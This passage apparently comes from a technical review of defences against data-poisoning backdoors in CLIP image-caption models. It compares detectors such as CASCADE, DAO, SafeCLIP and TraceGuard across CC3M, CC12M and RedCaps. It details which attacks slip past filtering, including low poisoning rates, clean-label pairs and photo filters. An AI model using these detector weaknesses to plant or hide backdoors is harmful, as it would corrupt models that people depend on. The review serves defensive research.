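| Average of nine | 96.14 | 45.84 | 98.67 | 5.79 |

CASCADE clearly improves on plain image-caption similarity. In the clean-label attack, the captions fit their images, but the second stage can still use the fact that they all name the same target. When the attacker adapted both the trigger and the captions to CASCADE, CASCADE's AUC was still between 93.85% and 95.77%.

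The comparison with other detectors is less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues say they re-ran them all under the same settings, with a ResNet-50. But their AUCs for DAO, the isolation score corrected for dimension, exactly match those Huang and colleagues reported for a vision transformer on the patch, blended picture, warping and periodic signal. With a ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues got at least 99.69% on all four. The DAO figures are also inconsistent with one another. For the patch, Chen and colleagues report an FPR of 2.06% at 100% recall, so every poisoned pair outranks at least 97.94% of the clean ones. The AUC must then be at least 97.94%, but they give 95.27%. These results therefore can't show that CASCADE is better than DAO.

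The poisoning rates are a bigger concern, because Chen and colleagues tested rates from 0.3% to 0.6% and from 2% to 10%, but a patch backdoor needs only about 0.01%. Even their lowest rate would put about 10,000 poisoned pairs in the full CC3M, compared with 332 at 0.01%. CASCADE relies on finding 100 poisoned pairs at the very top of its ranking, which is much easier when the dataset contains 10,000 of them than when it contains 332.

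### What the guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that, at a cut-off of 0.05, the second stage accepts a poisoned pair as clean at most 5% of the time. The proof assumes that the reference pairs and the tested poisoned pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The tested pair's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and only five of those give a p-value of 0.05 or less.

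Even then, the 5% error rate is an average over possible reference sets. The test compares every candidate with the same 100 captions, so the true error rate in any one dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. If 0.5% of the full CC3M were poisoned, a 5% error rate would let about 830 poisoned pairs through, more than enough for a patch backdoor.

CASCADE builds its reference set from the pairs with the highest Δ rather than at random. This probably favours captions that name the target directly. Poisoned captions that mention it in passing would then look unusual by comparison, and CASCADE would mark them as clean too often. Bashari and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary outlier detection. Removing the most suspicious items from a reference set of normal data also removes some unusual but normal ones, which can raise the error rate above the guaranteed level.

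Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is idealised and defend it with two tests. In the first, they found that between 92% and 98% of the 100 suspected pairs were poisoned in eight attacks, which did not include the clean-label attack. This shows that the reference set was mostly poisoned pairs, but not that it was representative of all the poisoned pairs.

In the second test, they mixed clean pairs into the reference set. With 80% clean pairs, the AUC for the patch was still 92.17% with 50 references and 99.05% with 400. Across the eight attacks, it never fell below 87%. This is good evidence that the ranking tolerates errors in the first stage, but the AUC doesn't measure how well the 0.05 cut-off works. If eight of the 100 references are clean captions that score at least as high as the church caption, its p-value is at least 9/101, or 0.089. That is above the cut-off,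 so CASCADE can't clear the caption. This fits Bashari and colleagues' finding that contamination usually makes conformal tests too cautious, which for CASCADE means throwing away clean data.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the reference set would probably contain a larger share of clean pairs than any in the test. With the patch at 0.5%, the 400 highest-scoring pairs included about 363 poisoned pairs and 37 clean ones. At 0.01%, if the scores were otherwise unchanged, the same score cut-off would select about 7 poisoned pairs and the same 37 clean ones. A reference set of 100 would also have to include lower-scoring pairs, so probably fewer than one in six would be poisoned.

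Even when a dataset contains no poison, CASCADE labels its 100 most mismatched pairs as suspected poison. If those pairs' captions resemble ordinary ones, the proof implies that CASCADE will clear an ordinary caption only about 5% of the time and leave most of the undecided pairs flagged. The most mismatched captions may be unusual enough to prevent this, but Chen and colleagues report no test on clean data.

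The guarantee also doesn't cover pairs that the first stage accepts. Training on those pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 36.72% for the clean-label attack and 89.27% for BadCLIP, so some of them were evidently poisoned. After the second stage, the rates fell to 0.84% and 0.26%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of leftover poison, but in their published algorithm the second stage only adds pairs to the clean set. The extra clean data may have weakened the backdoors, though it seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

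Having someone inspect the 100 suspected pairs would partly remedy this. Bashari and colleagues propose something similar, with a budget of around 50 hand-made labels, and remove only the items a person has confirmed don't belong. For CASCADE, this would take a few minutes and might also show that the dataset contains no obvious attack, but it wouldn't make the remaining pairs a random sample.

### Which datasets should be harder

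These detectors should work less well on CC12M than on CC3M, because more of CC12M's captions fit their images poorly. Similarity filtering and CASCADE's first stage should do even worse on RedCaps, whose titles are unchecked and often jokes.

CASCADE also depends on caption style. Its ClipCap network was trained on COCO, whose captions are uniform and descriptive, according to *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022). Flickr captions vary more and often add something the photo doesn't show. Reddit titles probably do too, so the predicted caption may be a poor guide to what a person would write. Chen and colleagues got similar results with five captioning models that differed in design and training data, but they did not test them on Reddit titles.

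RedCaps contains 12,000 empty captions, which all have the same text embedding. If 100 of them had the highest Δ values, they would fill the reference set, and the second stage would clear every caption about bananas. A defender who anticipates this can easily prevent it by removing empty captions first. Placeholder images from dead links could also fill the reference set in any of the three datasets.

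Text inside images also affects the scores. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that many captions in LAION-2B, a set of 2 billion pairs, repeat words printed in the image, and that CLIP models trained on such data may become biased towards spotting text. A plain filter would tend to rate these pairs as safe. CASCADE might rate them as suspicious, because Δ also rises when the real caption is much more similar to the image than the predicted one.

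Language should matter little for CC3M, CC12M and RedCaps, which are mainly in English. Chen and colleagues say that CASCADE may need a new mapping network for a multilingual dataset. SafeCLIP avoids this dependence by learning from the suspect dataset itself, but it has to learn how images and captions are connected during a brief joint epoch. It should therefore work best on large datasets with descriptive captions, and select fewer safe pairs when captions only loosely describe the images.

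## The same detectors tested on different datasets

Huang and colleagues repeated their CC3M experiments on CC12M and RedCaps, with a new CLIP model for each poisoned dataset. DAO, the isolation score that corrects for dimension, had an AUC above 99% for most triggers on all three datasets, but it did worse on the patch and the clean-label attack. SafeCLIP's selection step did very badly on the photo filter. The table gives these results in per cent, along with the ASR of the warping trigger, which varied widely.

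| Attack | Measure | CC3M | CC12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | AUC of DAO | 99.86 | 99.54 | 93.75 |
| Clean-label patch | AUC of DAO | 97.06 | 89.66 | 89.07 |
| Photo filter | AUC of SafeCLIP's selection step | 46.37 | 25.87 | 6.22 |
| Warping | ASR without a defence | 83.8 | 92.3 | 35.8 |

### Size and source

Comparing these three datasets roughly separates the effects of size and source. CC3M and CC12M both use alt text that Google's software checked against the images, but CC12M is almost four times as large and its other filters were looser. CC12M and RedCaps are about the same size, but RedCaps uses Reddit titles that nobody checked.

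For the patch attack, nearly all of DAO's drop in performance occurs between CC12M and RedCaps, where the source changes. DAO ranks a random clean image as more suspicious than a random patched one about once in 700 comparisons on CC3M, once in 220 on CC12M and once in 16 on RedCaps. For the clean-label attack, nearly all of the drop occurs between CC3M and CC12M, which differ in size and filtering. DAO ranks the clean image as more suspicious than the poisoned one about once in 34 comparisons on CC3M, once in 10 on CC12M and once in 9 on RedCaps.

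It makes sense that dataset size alone hardly affects detection of the patch. DAO compares images within random batches of 2,048, so at a fixed poisoning rate a batch has about the same number of poisoned images however large the dataset is. Size can affect detection only through the model, which trains on more clean data and more poison. If an attacker put just 300 poisoned pairs into CC12M, each batch would contain about 0.05 on average, so a poisoned image would be even less likely to share a batch with another. But the model might not learn the trigger as well, and Huang and colleagues did not test this.

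The drop on RedCaps is harder to explain, because DAO doesn't use captions to score images, although the model did learn from them. If a photo of a Shiba dog has the caption "mlem!", training does little to place it near other dog photos. Clean images in RedCaps may therefore be more scattered, which would make a patched image less unusual. Placeholder pictures from dead links could have a similar effect. Comparing the DAO scores of clean images across the datasets would help test this. If those scores are similar but patched images score lower on RedCaps, the cause must be how the model learned the patch.

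For the clean-label attack, the looser filters may matter more than the number of pairs. CC12M's captions are longer, and many are strings of tags, so a caption can mention bananas when the photo shows a smoothie or a supermarket. A patched banana photo would then be one of many odd images captioned with that word. By that argument, RedCaps should be at least as hard as CC12M, and it is harder, but by only 0.59 percentage points.

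The poisoning rate may be a simpler explanation than the content of the datasets. On CC3M, Huang and colleagues used lower rates for the patch and the clean-label attack than for the other backdoors, so DAO got worse on the two attacks with the fewest poisoned pairs. Perhaps the other triggers would also be harder to find on RedCaps at the patch's rate of 0.01%, and the patch would be easy to find at their rate of 0.1%. Targeted poisoning is a partial counterexample, since its rate was also 0.01% and DAO stayed above 99%. But its poisoned images are all copies of one picture, which is much easier to learn than a patch on many different photos. Running every trigger at the same few rates on all three datasets would show whether the rate explains the difference.

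### SafeCLIP's reversed ranking

SafeCLIP's selection step has an AUC of 6.22% on RedCaps, far below the 50% of random scoring. It separates poisoned pairs from clean ones very well but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 93.78%.

On average, a pair poisoned with the photo filter ranked as safer than about 94% of the clean pairs. On the full CC3M, SafeCLIP put 17.79% of pairs into its safe set. If it selected the same share of RedCaps, the safe set would include at least 65% of the poisoned pairs, given their average rank. In SafeCLIP's original tests with targeted poisoning, almost no poisoned pairs entered the safe set.

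A defender can't fix this by reversing the ranking, because that would lower SafeCLIP's AUC for the patch on CC3M from 83.42% to 16.58%. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker used a patch or a filter can't tell whether to reverse it.

SafeCLIP's single epoch of joint training may account for part of the decline, because an epoch is longer on a larger dataset. One epoch on RedCaps can have about five times as many training steps and poisoned pairs as one on Huang and colleagues' copy of CC3M. In the original tests, a second joint epoch let much more poison into the safe set. If Huang and colleagues kept the single epoch, the model had much more opportunity to learn the poisoned pairs before filtering on the larger datasets.

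Dataset size could explain the fall from 46.37% to 25.87% between CC3M and CC12M, but not the further fall to 6.22% on RedCaps, which is no larger than CC12M. The unchecked titles in RedCaps are a likelier cause of that second fall. After brief training, the model probably matches jokes and remarks to their photos rather poorly, so clean pairs get low similarities. Poisoned pairs are more regular because they all share a colour filter and the word "banana". Stopping the joint training after a fixed number of steps, instead of after one epoch, would show how much of the decline comes from size.

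Yang and colleagues say that SafeCLIP works on datasets of different sizes and distributions. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) of models trained with the whole method, whereas the detection results here come only from its selection step. None of their datasets was larger than CC3M or consisted of social media posts. They tested backdoor attacks that used a patch, a blended picture or warping as the trigger, as well as a clean-label attack. The test of a photo filter on RedCaps therefore adds both a new trigger and a new kind of dataset.

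### Other differences between the runs

The attacks also worked better on some datasets than on others, which makes the detection results harder to compare. Warping succeeded 83.8% of the time on CC3M and 92.3% on CC12M, but only 35.8% on RedCaps. An isolation score depends on the model having learned the trigger, so a low AUC on a weak attack is weak evidence about the dataset. This relationship isn't strict, because k-dist detected warping fairly well with the vision transformer on CC3M, even though the attack hardly worked in that setting.

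Noisy captions may have weakened the attack on RedCaps, as Yao and colleagues suggest for YFCC15M. But warping worked better on CC12M than on CC3M even though CC12M's captions are noisier, perhaps because the larger number of poisoned pairs outweighed the noise. Raising the poisoning rate on RedCaps until the attack succeeds as often as it does on CC3M would allow a fairer comparison of the detectors.

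Some of the CC12M models had a clean accuracy of 14.5%, while others reached about 27%. The poisoned pairs make up far too little of the data to cause this gap by displacing clean examples, so something else probably differed in training. The lower figure is even below the 17% that Huang and colleagues got from CC3M with about a quarter of the data. A model that has learned so much less about ordinary photos is likely to embed them differently, which could change every isolation score, so results from the low-accuracy models are weak evidence about CC12M.

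All the comparisons between the three datasets used one type of image encoder. On CC3M, changing the encoder affected the detection of some attacks more than changing the dataset did. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer lowered DAO's AUC on the blended picture from 99.88% to 84.50%, although the attack still worked nearly every time. Moving from CC3M to RedCaps lowered DAO's AUC by 8 percentage points on the clean-label attack and 6 on the patch.

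Huang and colleagues used only "banana" as the target in their comparison. The datasets probably contain different numbers and kinds of banana photos, which affects how unusual a patched one looks. Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE, their two-stage detector, with other targets on CC3M. Its AUC was between 99.3% and 99.9% for six attacks with "volcano" as the target, and between 98.2% and 99.5% when the dataset contained triggers for bananas, aeroplanes and volcanoes at the same time. The choice of target seems to matter little for CASCADE, which uses pretrained encoders. It may matter more for a detector whose model has to learn the trigger first.

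Huang and colleagues did not report repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how large a difference must be to be meaningful. The random choice of which images to poison should have little effect. With about 1,200 poisoned images in RedCaps, the standard error from that choice is at most 0.7 percentage points at an AUC of 93.75%, so it can't explain a drop of nearly 6 points. Variation between training runs could be much larger.

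Li and colleagues' results give some idea of this variation, but for ASR, not AUC. They trained three undefended models on each of three attacks, and the standard deviation of the ASR was about 3 percentage points for two attacks and 12.5 for the third. Their tests of the patch on a 100,000-pair sample of CC3M, which compared each defence with a matched undefended model, suggest even more variation. One defence lowered the ASR by 87.5 points, so its undefended model must have had an ASR of at least 87.5%. Another raised it by 75 points, so its undefended model must have had an ASR of at most 25%. These models may have differed in more than their random seeds, but with a range this wide, a single run on each dataset is weak evidence for how large a difference between datasets is or what causes it.

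### CASCADE on captions written by people

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE on CC3M and three smaller datasets: COCO, Visual Genome and Flickr-PASCAL. In all three smaller datasets, people wrote the captions or short descriptions for the images. Across eight attacks, the AUC on these three was between 95.54% and 99.21%. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for five of the attacks and the average of all eight.

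| Attack | CC3M | COCO | Visual Genome | Flickr-PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.99 | 98.46 | 98.29 | 98.19 |
| Blended picture | 99.99 | 99.16 | 98.74 | 98.12 |
| Warping | 99.99 | 98.47 | 98.48 | 97.28 |
| Periodic signal | 99.99 | 98.75 | 98.44 | 96.28 |
| BadCLIP | 93.58 | 97.26 | 97.88 | 95.69 |
| Average of eight | 99.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 97.0 |

CASCADE did slightly worse on all three datasets than on CC3M, except against BadCLIP. The worse results are surprising because CASCADE looks for captions that fit their images worse than expected, and captions that people wrote to describe a photo should be less noisy than alt text.

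Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on Flickr-PASCAL to its small size, its narrow purpose and the poorer match between its images and texts. The poor match is a weak explanation, because detection should then be even harder on CC3M's alt text. Size is a more convincing one. CASCADE uses the 100 most mismatched pairs as its reference set of poisoned examples. At the paper's standard poisoning rate of 0.5%, the full CC3M would contain about 16,600 poisoned pairs, so CASCADE needs to find only the most obvious 0.6% of them. If each of Flickr-PASCAL's roughly 30,000 images counts once, it would contain about 150 poisoned pairs, and CASCADE would have to rank two thirds of them in the top 100. Any clean pairs in the top 100 would contaminate the reference set. Running CASCADE on Flickr-PASCAL with a reference set of 20 pairs would test this explanation.

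The COCO result is also a weaker test than it seems, because CASCADE's caption network had already been trained on COCO. That training doesn't appear to have helped much, since the results on Visual Genome are just as good.

CASCADE therefore seems to carry over reasonably well between alt text and descriptions written by people. But the tests did not include Reddit titles, and those on the three smaller datasets omitted the clean-label attack, one of the two hardest attacks on CC3M.

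### Fixed rules on many datasets

Li and colleagues ran several filters on a wider range of data, including the CC3M sample, COCO and Flickr30K. They did not test CC12M or RedCaps, so Huang and colleagues' results on those two have no independent check. They also ran each attack on only one dataset, so if a filter caught more poison on COCO than on CC3M, the reason could be the dataset or the attack.

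This problem largely disappears for the share of clean pairs that a filter removes by mistake, if the filter checks each pair separately. VDC does this by asking questions about each image to check its text, so poison elsewhere in the dataset shouldn't affect whether it removes a clean pair.

| Dataset | Attacks tested | Clean pairs that VDC removed |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M sample | 5 | 31.00–31.11% |
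| Flickr30K | 1 | 15.80% |
| COCO | 3 | 10.03–10.65% |

The figures hardly change between attacks on the same dataset, but VDC removed three times as much clean data from CC3M as from COCO. This is some of the clearest evidence that a detector's errors can depend on where the captions come from. The difference between COCO and Flickr30K is also plausible, since Flickr captions are less uniform.

Bad captions explain only part of VDC's errors on CC3M. Human raters rejected about 10% of a CC3M sample, while VDC removed 31%, so people would probably have accepted many of the captions it removed. CC12M did worse in its own human evaluation, and RedCaps has never been evaluated this way. VDC would probably remove more clean pairs from both than from CC3M.

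Li and colleagues designed their own filter, TraceGuard, to work on different datasets without new settings. It assumes that an attacker needs many examples that push the model in the same direction, and looks for relationships between pairs. One of its six measures starts with an image's ten nearest neighbours and compares its caption with theirs:

$$
S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{NN}(i)} \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_j)
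$$

Here NN(i) is the set of the ten images closest to image i according to a pretrained CLIP model, and t is the embedding of a caption. If a patched photo of a dog has a caption about bananas, its ten nearest images will mostly show other dogs and have captions about dogs. A correct caption might have an average similarity of 0.7 to those captions, and the banana caption only 0.3. Unlike a plain similarity filter, this measure never compares an image directly with a caption.

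Another measure records how often a caption's most common short phrase appears in the dataset, since an attacker teaching the model about bananas has to repeat the word. TraceGuard combines its six measures into five rankings, counts how many place a pair in the top 10%, and uses these counts to choose which pairs to remove. It uses the same pretrained encoders, ten neighbours and 10% cutoff for every dataset, but the rankings and the number of pairs removed depend on the data.

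TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 attacks. It also removed between 3.58% and 4.81% of the clean pairs in the five attacks on the CC3M sample, and between 0% and 5.31% in the three on COCO. These results are encouraging for fixed settings, but TraceGuard compares pairs with one another, so the attack can affect which clean pairs it removes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, it removed 3.95% of the clean examples in one attack and 10.04% in another.

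TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs in clean datasets that came from a single source, but 20% of the pairs in a clean dataset that combined several. A likely reason is that a phrase common in one source can be rare in the mixture, so a group of similar pairs that share it looks much like a planted set. This could be a serious problem for large web datasets, which mix thousands of sources. RedCaps has only three image hosts, but its 350 subreddits each have their own habits.

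TraceGuard also has trouble with rare poison. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++, an attack with an optimised trigger, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%. Yet it caught all the poison in their main experiment, where the reported percentages fit a rate of 0.3% (300 poisoned pairs in 100,000). These results are hard to reconcile, though the experiments may have differed in other ways. Both used rates far above the 0.01% that a patch needs in CC3M.

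### What each test carried over

Whether these methods transfer depends on what the researchers kept when they changed datasets.

| Method | New for each dataset | Kept unchanged | Sense of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO | CLIP model | Scoring procedure | Re-run method |
| SafeCLIP's selection step | CLIP model, bell curves | Scoring procedure, probably the training schedule | Re-run method, partly carried-over setting |
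| CASCADE | Bell curves, reference captions | Encoders and caption network, apparently also the settings | Carried-over model |
| VDC | Nothing | Models and decision rule | Carried-over model and setting |
| TraceGuard | Rankings, number of pairs removed | Encoders and rules | Carried-over model and setting |

Huang and colleagues tested DAO on the most relevant datasets, but they tested transfer only in the weakest sense. Scoring RedCaps with a model trained on CC3M would probably fail, because that model would not have learned the trigger.

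The tests of VDC and TraceGuard were much harder because the detectors had to select pairs for removal using rules fixed in advance. But these tests used a small sample of CC3M and datasets that are mostly cleaner than web data.

### One detector in different laboratories

Results can also differ when two groups test the same detector on the same dataset. For DAO on the blended picture in CC3M, Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 99.88%, while Chen and colleagues report 84.50%. Both groups say they used a ResNet-50. This gap is much bigger than either of DAO's drops between CC3M and RedCaps.

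The experiments used different poisoning rates and starting models. Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, and Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5%. The higher rate shouldn't hurt DAO, which still worked almost perfectly on the patch at 5%. Huang and colleagues trained their model from scratch and got a clean accuracy of about 17%. Chen and colleagues report 59.69% for a model trained on clean data, with a very low learning rate and only 10 epochs. A model can't get that accurate from CC3M alone, so they must have started with a pretrained one. Clean images would already have well-ordered neighbourhoods in such a model, and it's hard to predict whether this would help or hinder DAO.

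However, Chen and colleagues' other results don't fit an AUC of 84.50%. Their false positive rate for DAO on the blended picture contradicts it, just as their two figures for the patch contradict each other. Removing the pairs DAO flagged also reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.60%, with a clean accuracy of 56.56%. A detector with an AUC of 84.50% could hardly have done this without discarding a lot of clean data.

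The figure of 84.50% is one of the four DAO results that match those Huang and colleagues published for a vision transformer. Several results for other detectors coincide as well:

- The false positive rates of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*'s early-loss score are 99.48%, 90.01% and 89.78% for the patch, the blended picture and warping in both papers. Huang and colleagues measured them at 95% recall, and Chen and colleagues give them for 100% recall.
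- SafeCLIP's false positive rates for the patch, the blended picture, warping and the periodic signal are 52.62%, 74.06%, 46.54% and 49.23% in both papers, again for different levels of recall.
- Three of the shares of poisoned pairs that SafeCLIP caught at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, including 83.42% for the patch, equal AUCs from Huang and colleagues' experiments at lower rates.

Chen and colleagues say they re-ran all these methods under the same settings, but different measures at different poisoning rates would not normally agree to the second decimal place so often. Whatever the reason, the matching entries can't count as independent evidence about the older detectors. CASCADE's own results have no counterpart in the earlier paper, so the matches don't directly affect them.

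Two groups' results are easier to compare for plain similarity filtering. On the patch, Li and colleagues caught 97.40% of the poisoned pairs while removing 4.55% of the clean ones, which is compatible with the AUC of 99.64% that Chen and colleagues report. On BadCLIP, Li and colleagues caught 97.73% while removing 3.60% of the clean pairs. These rates imply an AUC of at least 94.2%, but Chen and colleagues report 90.10%. The two groups used different samples and possibly different versions of the trigger, so a gap of four points isn't surprising, but it is about two thirds as large as DAO's drop on the patch between CC3M and RedCaps.

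The largest disagreement is over Huang and colleagues' detector. It did no better than chance on the patch when Li and colleagues tested it, probably with embeddings from a model that had not learned the poison. It did just as badly on COCO in an attack with mismatched captions, catching 0.40% of the poisoned pairs and removing 1.41% of the clean ones. Plain similarity filtering caught 99.68% of the same poison and removed 4.74% of the clean pairs. On its own, this comparison suggests that isolation scores are useless on both alt text and captions written by people, while Huang and colleagues' results suggest that they work on almost any dataset.

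## Choosing how much data to remove

A defence that ranks pairs by suspicion protects a model only if the defender then deletes the most suspicious pairs and trains on the rest. Deleting too few may leave enough poisoned pairs to plant the backdoor, and deleting too many wastes good data.

Defenders can easily tell when they have removed too much data, but not when they have removed too little. They can measure clean accuracy on ordinary photos, but can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without knowing the trigger. Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting how much data is removed to balance accuracy against security, but a defender who tried this would see only the change in accuracy.

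### Retraining on CC3M

Huang and colleagues ranked the pairs in poisoned copies of CC3M with DAO, the isolation score that corrects for dimension. They deleted the top 10% and trained a CLIP model from scratch on the rest. In their copy of the dataset, 10% is about 230,000 pairs, or about 1,000 times the number of poisoned pairs in the patch attack. The table gives percentages.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
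|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 9.6 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Warping | 83.8 | 0.5 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Blended picture | 75.9 | 0.6 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Periodic signal | 67.3 | 0.2 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 0.6 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
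| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 16.3 |

Filtering stopped seven of the nine attacks almost completely. Deleting 1% of the data was enough for the patch trigger. For the other triggers, Huang and colleagues recommend deleting 5% to 10%, though even 10% was not quite enough for the photo filter or for several targets.

The photo filter is a surprising exception, because DAO catches 95% of its poisoned pairs while flagging only 0.27% of the clean ones. A poisoned pair that escapes a 10% cut must rank as less suspicious than about 10% of the clean pairs. With DAO's AUC of 99.62%, at most 3.8% of the poisoned pairs can rank that low, so about 90 or fewer of the 2,300 kept the ASR at 9.6%.

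A 10% cut left at least as many poisoned pairs from the clean-label attack. DAO has to flag 11.45% of clean pairs to catch 95% of that attack's 1,600 poisoned pairs, so a 10% cut must miss at least 5% of them, or about 80. Yet the ASR fell to zero, probably because the model learns the trigger less effectively from clean-label pairs. A defender therefore can't treat any single number of missed pairs as safe.

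In both exceptions, the remaining poison was weak enough that a change in training could counter it. When Huang and colleagues added self-supervised objectives, which don't rely on matching images with captions, the attack success rate fell to 0.3% for the photo filter and 0.2% for several targets.

### Why accuracy hardly fell

Clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any of these tests. Huang and colleagues think this is because much of the data DAO removes is useless for training. As evidence, they cite the "image no longer available" placeholders that dead links leave in CC3M.

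But they didn't report how many of the deleted pairs were placeholders, or the effect of deleting a random 10% instead. Li and colleagues ran this kind of control on a smaller sample of CC3M. They deleted as many random pairs as their own filter had removed, and clean accuracy was 58.15%, compared with 58.00% for the full sample. Deleting a few per cent of the pairs may have little effect on clean accuracy, whichever pairs they are.

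ImageNet accuracy may also miss some of the damage from filtering. Huang and colleagues tested the models on seven image collections, including ImageNet, and trained a linear probe for each. For most attacks, filtering changed the probes' average accuracy by less than a point. For three triggers with one target, the average fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on photos of food fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. This was a single training run, so the drop may be due to chance, but it doesn't fit the claim that removing 10% has no effect.

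Huang and colleagues retrained models only on CC3M, and only with a ResNet-50 image encoder. For CC12M and RedCaps, they report only how well the detectors rank the pairs. Computing time is a likely reason, since filtering and retraining on CC3M took 900 GPU-hours and each CC12M model takes about four times as long to train. It is therefore unknown whether a 10% cut would also be enough on those datasets.

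### From AUC to false alarms

A rough calculation can at least suggest what to expect. Suppose that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, and let d be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Then

$$
\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_{95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)
$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and FPR₉₅ is the false positive rate at 95% recall. The first formula is a special case of one in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, and the second follows from an equation in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*. Together they turn an AUC into a false positive rate.

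For the patch on CC3M, DAO's AUC is 99.86%. Since Φ(2.99) = 0.9986, d is 2.99 × √2, or 4.23. The formula then gives a false positive rate of Φ(−2.58), or about 0.5%, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.28%. The next table compares the formula with more of their measurements for DAO on CC3M, in per cent.

| Image encoder | Attack | Estimated FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Patch | 0.5 | 0.28 |
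| ResNet-50 | Three triggers, several targets | 6 | 4.30 |
| ResNet-50 | Clean-label patch | 15 | 11.45 |
| Vision transformer | Warping | 22 | 32.54 |
| Vision transformer | Patch | 24 | 30.33 |
| Vision transformer | Blended picture | 58 | 71.68 |

The estimates are too high for the ResNet-50 and too low for the vision transformer. They are usually within a factor of two, which is accurate enough to tell a small problem from a large one.

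On RedCaps, DAO's AUC for the patch is only slightly lower, at 93.75%, but the formula gives a false positive rate of about 30%. Catching 95% of the 1,200 poisoned pairs would mean deleting roughly 3.6 million of the 12 million clean ones.

This estimate depends heavily on the two bell curves, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that real data don't follow this model. Without the bell curves, an AUC of 93.75% is compatible with any false positive rate from 1.3% to 100%, depending on whether a few missed pairs are very well hidden or many are slightly hidden. Huang and colleagues could calculate the real figure from scores they already have.

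The same model also roughly estimates the effect of a defender using CC3M's 10% cut on the other datasets. The table uses Huang and colleagues' poisoning rates, 0.01% for the patch and 0.07% for the clean-label attack.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned pairs | Estimated number missed by a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CC3M | 230 | Fewer than 1 |
| Patch | CC12M | 1,240 | 10 |
| Patch | RedCaps | 1,200 | 220 |
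| Clean-label patch | CC3M | 1,600 | 130 |
| Clean-label patch | CC12M | 8,700 | 2,700 |
| Clean-label patch | RedCaps | 8,400 | 2,700 |

If these estimates are roughly right, the 10% cut doesn't carry over to the larger datasets. It would leave about as many patched pairs in RedCaps as Huang and colleagues needed to backdoor a model trained on CC3M. For the clean-label attack, it would leave more poisoned pairs in each of the larger datasets than CC3M contained before filtering. The extra clean data in the larger datasets may make the remaining poisoned pairs somewhat less effective, but the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset.

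### How TraceGuard chooses a cutoff

A defender could instead use each dataset's contents to decide how much data to remove from it. TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed to do this when the poisoning rate is unknown.

It relies on the idea that poisoned pairs must push the model in the same direction, however ordinary each one looks. Li and colleagues show, with an approximation, that the strength of this push depends on how many pairs share a pattern and how well their individual effects line up. TraceGuard can't observe those effects without training the model, so it measures six things that might reveal them:

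- how similar a pair's caption is to the captions of the ten nearest images
- how similar its image is to the images of the ten nearest captions
- whether one reaches different pairs by going from image neighbours to caption neighbours than by going the other way round
- how much closer the pair is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other
- how common its most frequent short phrase is in the dataset
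- how much better its caption fits those of the nearest images after deleting one phrase

If a photo of a dog has a caption about bananas, starting from the image leads to other dogs, while starting from the caption leads to pictures of bananas. Because these results differ, the pair scores high on the third measure. Deleting "banana" would make the caption fit the dog captions better, which raises the pair's score on the sixth.

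No single measure catches enough of the poisoned pairs. On BadCLIP, a backdoor with an optimised trigger, the best one caught only 28% of them when it flagged 5% of the clean pairs. TraceGuard therefore counts how many of its five combined rankings place a pair in the top 10%. It then selects one ranking whose top pairs also rank highly in the others. The remaining choice is how far down that ranking to remove pairs.

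For this it tries eleven fixed shares of the dataset, from 1% to 70%. For each share p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count among the selected pairs minus the average count among the rest. It picks the share with the highest value of

$$
p\,(c - 2)
$$

considering only shares with a contrast of at least 1. Multiplying by p favours larger selections, and subtracting 2 penalises those that include too many ordinary pairs. An invented example shows how the two balance:

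| Share selected (p) | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast (c) | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.46 | 4.04 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.15 |

TraceGuard would select 5% here. The top 1% stands out more clearly, but selecting only that would miss many pairs that are nearly as suspicious.

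This selection is provisional. TraceGuard next looks for phrases that many of the selected pairs share but are uncommon in the whole dataset. If it finds any, it builds a new set from all the pairs containing them, including pairs below the cutoff. Otherwise, it looks for a sharp drop in one of the measures near the top and selects only the pairs above it. It removes the new set with the highest contrast, or the provisional one if no new set qualifies.

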